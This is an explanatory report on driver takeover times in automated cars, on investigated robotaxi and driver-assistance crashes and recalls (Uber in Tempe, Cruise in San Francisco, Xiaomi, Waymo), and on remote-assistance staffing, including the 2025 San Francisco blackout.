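A motorway exit gives the driver much more notice than an unexpected obstacle. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is wrong. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a second task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers with a second task were slower, and their times varied more.

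The driver who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to hurry and may have finished reading a paragraph first, so the figure does not show that anyone needs that long in an emergency. But it does suggest that some willing and capable drivers may still be getting ready when the ten-second wait in UN Regulation No. 157 ends and the automatic stop begins. The escalating warning that the regulation requires should speed up many of them.

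### What 129 studies found together

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation describes differences between experimental conditions, so it does not show how much takeover times vary among drivers who get the same warning.

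The researchers compared conditions within each study to find what causes takeover time to change. The table shows the average change. Each comparison with a visual request is based on five or fewer studies.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
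| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The first row explains much of the disagreement between studies. Drivers who have more time take longer to take over, because they use it to check the mirrors or move back into a driving position. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was careful, and a short one may mean only that the situation was urgent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time and would do better to give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards from further away.

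Holding a phone delays the takeover by over a second (second row), probably because the driver has to put it down and move both arms. The researchers recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover request could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead. They found no clear effect of age, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

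Whether the car hits the carpet depends on how quickly its own driver takes over. Even when an alert produces a short average takeover time, many drivers can still take over too late. Suppose a manufacturer compares two alerts, and takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The averages and spreads below are invented.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Slower than 5 s | Slower than 7 s |
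|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert A | 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 9% | 2% |
| Alert B | 3.3 s | 0.8 s | 3% | 0.05% |

Alert A has the better average, but with a seven-second budget it leaves about 40 times as many drivers with no time. Eriksson and Stanton criticise handover research for designing for the mean or median instead of the full range of drivers.

Published average takeover times leave out drivers who never respond, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, those drivers have no takeover time to include. The researchers found that conditions with slower averages also tend to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest responses are. But it is little help in predicting what a driver who has fallen asleep will do, and the researchers warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

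### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

All of this assumes the car asks for help. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice the carpet even if the car does not. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving.

For 30 minutes, each driver sat in a Volvo XC90 that steered and kept its distance behind another car almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The object had been visible for a few seconds earlier in the approach, before the car in front hid it again.

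In the first experiment, 30 drivers received short instructions to supervise and no reminders. The Volvo braked by itself for the inflatable car two seconds before impact, and only one driver had steered by then. During the half-hour, 11 drivers took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and later pressed the accelerator when asked to brake.

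In the other two experiments the car did nothing about the obstacle, so the driver had to act. The second experiment added reminders to watch the road and a two-page manual on the car's limits. The third used half an hour of classroom training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and showed drivers what to do. Half of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

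| Experiment | Obstacle | Reminders | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bag | Eyes on road | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Bag | Eyes on road | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Inflatable car | Eyes on road | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Bag | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Inflatable car | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle. Nearly all of the 76 were looking at the road in the last two seconds. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of the same drivers frame by frame. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

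According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers crashed because they had watched the car handle everything for half an hour and assumed it would handle the bag too. One driver was about to steer but held back, thinking the car would do it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to deal with the obstacle at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the rest. Pipkorn and colleagues counted 21 crashes among the 46 drivers with high trust and none among the 26 with low trust.

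Drivers gave the trust ratings after the event, which weakens them as evidence. Someone who has just driven into a bag without reacting has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car. The setting may also have raised the number of crashes, because there was no other traffic and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo's own staff may also trust a Volvo more than most people would.

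In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. With groups this small, the rule's effect could plausibly be anything from a cut of 15 percentage points in the crash rate to a rise of nearly 30. The experiment does establish that a driver can hold the wheel, look straight at an obstacle and still not realise that they have to steer. Neither a steering-wheel sensor nor a camera pointed at the driver's eyes can detect this lack of understanding.

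Louw and colleagues (2016) tested 75 drivers in simulated Level 2 cars, using fog and extra tasks to cut some drivers off from the road more than others. When the system asked drivers to attend to a developing event, differences in where they looked disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator experiment, which included driving after dark, found that people responded to hazards later and with less time to spare in hands-off Level 2 driving than when they drove manually.

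### Sound, vibration and staged warnings

The clearest finding on alerts is that a light or an icon alone is not enough, because a driver who is reading may not see it. The statistical model by Zhang and colleagues predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent request with a sound, 2.66 seconds without the sound, and 1.80 seconds with vibration added. This supports the proposal to require a touch signal in urgent requests under the new UN rules.

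More elaborate signals have not made drivers take over faster. Requests that indicate the direction of the hazard had almost no effect on average takeover time. Knowing the direction could still help a driver find an obstacle, such as a carpet, and steer to the correct side of it, but takeover time does not measure this.

Staged warnings can keep drivers attentive. In the second Volvo experiment, a driver who looked away for 3.4 seconds got a silent message. After seven seconds, or if the driver ignored the message, the icon turned red and the car slowed slightly. No driver looked away for more than eight seconds, whereas more than a third did in the first experiment. Yet five of the 16 drivers hit the bag. Drivers looked at the road as the messages instructed, but the messages did not warn them that the car would not respond to the bag.

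A warning about the obstacle itself might correct that mistake. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers in the same situation would respond earlier if prompted, and that the earlier the prompt came, the earlier they would respond. For the carpet, "Obstacle ahead, brake now" would probably work better than "Stay attentive", provided the car has detected something.

Some designers would instead show the driver continuously how confident the system is, for instance with a strip of light that changes colour. Zhang and colleagues found that lights at the edge of the driver's vision showing the state of the automation or the surroundings barely changed average takeover time. A confidence display might still help a driver who is supervising, because it could show that the system's confidence is low before anything goes wrong. But it would do harm if the system were confident and wrong. If the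 software mistook the carpet for tarmac, the strip would stay green, and a driver who might have braked could wait instead.

### What false alarms do to the response

A driver who has had many false requests will sensibly look for the danger before braking. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers in the five-second group who braked had, on average, about 19 metres more than they needed for a hard stop. The car covers that distance in just over half a second, so if past false alarms made drivers check the road for that long before braking, the average driver could no longer stop in time.

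Takeover experiments provide little evidence on how much false alarms delay a driver's response. Zhang and colleagues coded their 129 studies for 18 variables, including the driver's age, the type of signal and the fidelity of the simulator, but not the rate of false alarms. They found that drivers respond one second faster to a repeated request, but this finding comes mainly from experiments in which the driver really had to take over. Repetition may slow drivers down if most requests are false alarms caused by shadows.

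Missed alarms seem to reduce trust less than one might expect. Halfway through the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. Either the one obvious failure did not make every driver watchful, or their trust had recovered by then.

Slowing down without alerting the driver avoids some of these false requests, but it also gives drivers less practice at taking over. A driver who gets one request a year never has the practice that made people faster in the experiments.

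### Test tracks and real traffic

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which could make them slower to respond. Zhang and colleagues think simulators show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in seconds. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that nobody knows how far the delays and harsh manoeuvres found in simulators also occur on the road. They had 17 drivers take over on a test track before a road-work zone, but that is too few drivers to answer the question.

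*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) used the same kind of scene as the Volvo experiments, in which the car ahead swerves and uncovers an obstacle. This time the car was fully in charge, and it asked the driver to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach the object. Drivers responded more safely when they were asked earlier.

*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, reports that every participant switched the automation off within ten seconds of the request. The order and timing of their actions varied. Their responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already had. If that holds more widely, a car that detects its driver looking down should issue the request sooner.

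This result gives some support to the ten-second wait in Regulation No. 157. But switching off the automation is only the start of a takeover, and a driver can do it by reflex without knowing what is in the lane.

### What happens after months of use

The drivers in these experiments had used the automation for only minutes. Gold and colleagues asked drivers to take over after about 14 minutes, and Victor and colleagues introduced the obstacle after 30 minutes. An owner who commutes by motorway might use such a system for 200 hours a year.

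Longer experience with the car could make drivers better or worse at taking over. If half an hour of smooth driving is enough to make trained people wait for the car to act, a year of it may make them even more likely to wait. Owners may instead learn where their car struggles, such as at a particular junction or in low sun, and watch more closely there. That would help less with an unfamiliar obstacle like the carpet, because the owner has not seen the car fail at it. Longer use also means that drivers get drowsy, form phone habits and share the car with family members who never read the manual.

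Manufacturers could measure some of this from cars already on the road. The useful measure would be how long drivers take to respond to each takeover request, broken down by months of ownership and number of earlier false alarms, and including requests that nobody answered.

### When the driver is a useful fallback

Relying on a driver is easiest to justify when the car can predict well in advance that it will need one, as it can before a motorway exit or mapped roadworks. Even in the Volvo experiments, 72% of the drivers who had to act avoided the obstacle without any warning.

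The carpet is a poor case for a handover because, even if the car detects it 150 metres away, the driver has only 4.5 seconds at full speed, less than the shorter warning in Gold's experiment. If the car fails to detect the carpet, the driver may be watching the road but still wait for the car to brake. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act.

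A car can brake for the carpet and alert the driver at the same time, but the handover then needs careful design. In Gold's simulator, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. If a car on the motorway worked the same way, a startled driver who grabbed the wheel could cancel the emergency braking that was about to stop the car.

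## Crashes and recalls on public roads

Evidence from public roads comes after the event, from crash investigators and from the recall reports that manufacturers file with regulators. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers choose the obstacle and know in advance what the car should do. The most detailed accounts from public roads describe a failure second by second, and in several cases the software first detected the obstacle in good time.

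### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo test car was approaching at 72 km/h under the control of Uber's experimental ADS. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

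| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
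| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predicted path kept changing. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the object was moving steadily sideways towards the car. A simpler program that ignored labels and kept the positions might have predicted the collision.

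A pedestrian crossing a road at night is not unusual, but the woman was unfamiliar to Uber's software because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

The car was about 107 metres from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her, and hard braking could have stopped it in 28 metres. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained. Stopping at the system's deceleration limit of 7 m/s² would have taken 27 metres. Uber had also limited how quickly the deceleration could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, longer than the time left before impact.

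The software did not brake hard even then. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in any emergency, while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over. The company was worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the danger was still there after one second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

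Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the one-second delay, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

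An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well. It would have given her 1.2 seconds, and the drivers in Gold's simulator took about two seconds to brake even with the shorter warning. It would have been better to act earlier, while the label was switching back and forth. A label that changes several times in a second is a sign that the software has not reliably identified the object. When the switching began, the car was still more than 70 metres away and could have stopped within 50 metres by braking at a gentle 4 m/s². The system had no rule for slowing the car when the label kept changing.

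The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. This is only one person's case, but half-hour experiments don't cover such long exposure to automated driving.

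The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the system could have avoided her less often in practice. Even so, the simulation is fairly good evidence for keeping a simple backup, and Uber had disabled one without fully replacing it.

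Uber changed all of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and the car could brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. Uber also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and let deceleration build up four times as fast. With only this faster buildup and no delay, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 37 km/h.

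Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But by then the cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h, which is a very easy test. Uber also replayed the crash data through the new software and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that recording, so the result shows that they repaired a known fault but reveals little about faults they had not yet found.

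### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the lane of the Cruise robotaxi beside it. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed both documents without outside funding and combined them into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

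The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before it hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path conflicted with the car's, not whether the two might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her.

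Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would just have avoided hitting her. The software issued the command half a second later, after it had detected something in front of the car but not reliably identified it. Braking for an unidentified object was the right design, and the car did brake for one here, but too late to reduce its speed at impact by more than about 1 km/h. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", but Koopman points out that the hard braking came only after contact.

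Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman doesn't dispute that the Nissan's driver started the sequence, but he objects that the Cruise car had sped up beforehand, from about 9 to 22 km/h, the whole time she was crossing its lane. It did so because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but speeding up left the car less time to respond to anything unexpected.

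The car's behaviour after the first stop is easier to judge. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. The collision software estimated the woman's position inaccurately and classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to stop the car in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software looked for another place to stop.

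A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car reached 12 km/h. It stopped only because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

The Cruise car alerted the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona within seconds by sending a short video, and staff had a live connection within five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already pulling over. The alert could have helped only if the car had stayed where it was until somebody answered.

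This is the most serious case against assuming that a roadside stop is always safe. Koopman calls a "minimal risk condition" a relative term at best, and argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that Cruise preferred to clear the lane because the public had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. Waiting can also do harm, and on an unlit motorway it could lead to another crash. On a city street, after hitting something unidentified at 30 km/h, waiting for a remote assistant does very little harm by comparison.

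Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the corrected version would have kept the car still. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof of an intent to mislead. A researcher who relied on the company's first account would have recorded an ordinary collision and missed the dragging, which was the most important failure.

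### Anhui, 2025: an alert with seconds to spare

The Xiaomi SU7 is an electric car with Level 2 driver assistance. On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in the Chinese province of Anhui, where roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead. According to Xiaomi, the car gave the alert "Obstacle ahead" at 22:44:24, and the driver began to steer or brake at 22:44:25. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the alert, at an estimated 97 km/h, and three people died.

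The times come from the company, not an independent investigator, and are too imprecise to show whether the car could have stopped by itself after the alert. If the impact came four seconds after the alert, the barrier was about 120 metres away when the alert sounded. Hard braking from the car's speed takes 90 metres, including a half-second delay, so the car could have stopped by itself. If the impact came after two seconds, the barrier was only about 60 metres away, and even with perfect braking the car would have hit it at around 75 km/h.

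The driver reacted quickly compared with drivers in the takeover experiments, but not quickly enough at motorway speed. The timeline does not show how the software had interpreted the roadworks before 22:44:24.

In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would update the software in more than 116,000 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. The car in Anhui could have failed at any of these three stages, and the regulator's explanation does not establish which.

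### Flooded roads

Waymo's recent recalls concern cars with no driver to warn. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. It slowed down but still drove in. Waymo reported the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), writing that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

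The car detected the hazard, and slowing down was a sensible first response, but the car then had to decide whether to stop. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the car kept going or whether it requested advice from a remote assistant.

Waymo had already recalled its software in 2024 for a related mistake, after an empty car drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix. The car had detected the pole, but the software had given it a low score for the damage a collision would cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes another recall, of 1,212 vehicles, over collisions with gates and chains. Waymo filed that report in May 2025 but had begun replacing the software the previous November, so the date of a recall can be a poor guide to when a fault was on the road.

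On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, and the company was still developing a permanent one when it filed the report on 6 May. Such restrictions can work well for a forecast storm but are less useful when a water main bursts on a dry day.

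### Closed motorway lanes

Self-driving cars have now repeatedly encountered a semantic anomaly that had seemed hypothetical, a row of cones across a motorway ramp. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a motorway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put in place measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

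On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. These bring the number of entries in the filing to 13. The true number of incidents may be higher, because Waymo writes that its safety committee also considered "other events".

Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. A car that fails to recognise the zone needs better perception, or some understanding of what cones are for, whereas one that recognises it and enters anyway, perhaps to keep clear of something in the next lane, needs a better ranking of dangers. The filing does not break down the 13 entries by cause, so an outsider cannot tell which problem was more common.

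Five entries on one day and seven on another illustrate how failures can cluster in a fleet that runs the same software. The April measures did not prevent the May entries, which happened in another city and involved cones in the road instead of signs at a ramp.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Waymo called the matter "an area of improvement" and said it had voluntarily restricted motorway driving. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them a higher priority, according to the Waymo filing. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, no longer only when it is certain. Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone by mistake. It began resuming motorway driving on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update.

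Recognising a hazard once is not always enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for school buses but set off again too early.

### Why cases do not give a failure rate

A single well-documented crash can prove that a type of failure is possible. The Tempe crash showed that an object's label can change as the car approaches it. Estimating how often a failure happens requires comparing the number of failures with the number of opportunities. Waymo's 13 entries would be alarming if its cars had encountered 26 closures and reassuring if they had encountered 100,000, but the filing does not say how many they encountered.

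With very rare events, even knowing the distance driven helps only a little. Quinn Emanuel described the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Suppose such injuries occur independently, at an average of μ per five million miles. The usual 95% range for μ after one event runs from the value at which one or more events would have a 2.5% chance, to the value at which one or fewer would:

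1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 gives μ ≈ 0.025

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ ≈ 5.6

The true rate could therefore be anything from one injury in 0.9 million miles to one in about 200 million. Cruise used past driving data and simulation to make its own estimate for the fault in its collision software. In its recall report, it expected a collision with a risk of serious injury once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 200 million miles with the fault would have between two and 20 such collisions.

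Comparisons with human drivers use many more crashes, mostly ordinary ones. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employed most of the researchers, but its crash reports are public and the differences are large, so this is good evidence that the cars were safer overall than human drivers on the roads studied.

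The comparison covers only surface streets, so the result does not extend to motorways, where the construction-zone entries happened and where the carpet lies. It also averages over several software versions, some of which Waymo has since replaced. The human figures need a correction for crashes that nobody reported to the police, and the size of that correction affects the result for minor injuries.

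Robotaxis could have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but more involving unfamiliar obstacles. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them caused by debris, and robotaxis have 20 over the same distance, five of them caused by debris. The robotaxis have 80% fewer injury crashes in total but five times as many caused by debris. No published total rules out such a pattern.

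Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. If a car drives between cones into a construction zone and gets through without crashing, those miles still count as safe in the comparison.

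## Remote assistance when the car asks for help

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, but it can send a question to a person in an operations centre. This is useful mainly once the car has stopped, because an answer usually takes seconds.

### What the car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car sends a remote assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can answer a simple question with yes or no. For harder ones, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path round an obstacle.

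Seven American companies described their remote assistance arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, the car sends a proposed plan with its request for help. The remote assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

Cars behave differently while they wait for help. Waymo's cars keep using their sensors and resolve most of their questions themselves before anyone answers. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl before they ask. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless lorries, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

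In all these systems the car can reject the advice. Waymo describes a case in which an assistant proposed a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional reports only percentages, so the number of obstacles that still need a human could have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

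If the software misclassifies the carpet as tarmac, the car sends no request for help, even though a remote assistant watching the video might have recognised the carpet at once.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes over a video link, goes beyond remote assistance. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff never do it. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its operators can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 16 km/h, for example to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

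Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. On a fast road, a specially trained assistant could prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 3 km/h with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. In the same letter, Waymo says that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but this is a passing remark about unnamed rivals and therefore weak evidence of what Chinese operators do.

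Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the line between advice and driving is less clear than the companies claim. In his view, an assistant who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving without touching a steering wheel. He suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it is asking for help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if the waiting car simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not.

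### Staffing and delay

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers published in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Delay means the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | Remote driving | Assistants | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 3 km/h tool | About 70 on duty, in the US and the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
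| Tesla | Up to 16 km/h, as a last resort | Texas and California | Not given |
| Zoox | No | US | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | No | US | 200 ms |
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars, which works out to one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot judge whether that is enough assistants.

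Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for advice. The concern is much stronger for remote driving than for advice, where the extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines makes little difference because the assistant also has to look at the scene and choose an answer. Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the speed of the connection matters less than whether an assistant is free.

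### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The utility PG&E said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits at the junction for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power outages.

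Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for remote assistance rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

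Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car manually. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

The effects on emergency services were more serious than these totals show. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, not cars.) The surge overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for first responders as well as the remote assistants.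 The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and blamed the surge in requests. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. KQED reports that the supervisors were not convinced by its promises.

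Several experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's account suggests that the cause was a backlog instead. That fits Koopman's early view in Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, which by the company's timeline would have been almost an hour before it did.

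### Why the questions arrived together

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a backlog like this can build up. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer 120 questions an hour, or 8,400 in total. If 1,000 cars each ask twice an hour, the assistants receive 2,000 questions and are idle most of the time. If a blackout raises the rate to ten an hour per car, they receive 10,000, and the backlog grows by 1,600 questions every hour. By the end of the first hour, a new question waits more than 11 minutes.

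This assumes that the cars keep asking for help at the same rate while they wait. In practice, a car held at one junction cannot reach the next, so the queue eventually levels off, but with some cars stationary at any moment. If each car asks after every six minutes of driving, about 160 of the 1,000 will be standing still, for a little over a minute each. If each asks three times as often, after every two minutes of driving, about 720 will be standing still, more than four times as many, for about five minutes each.

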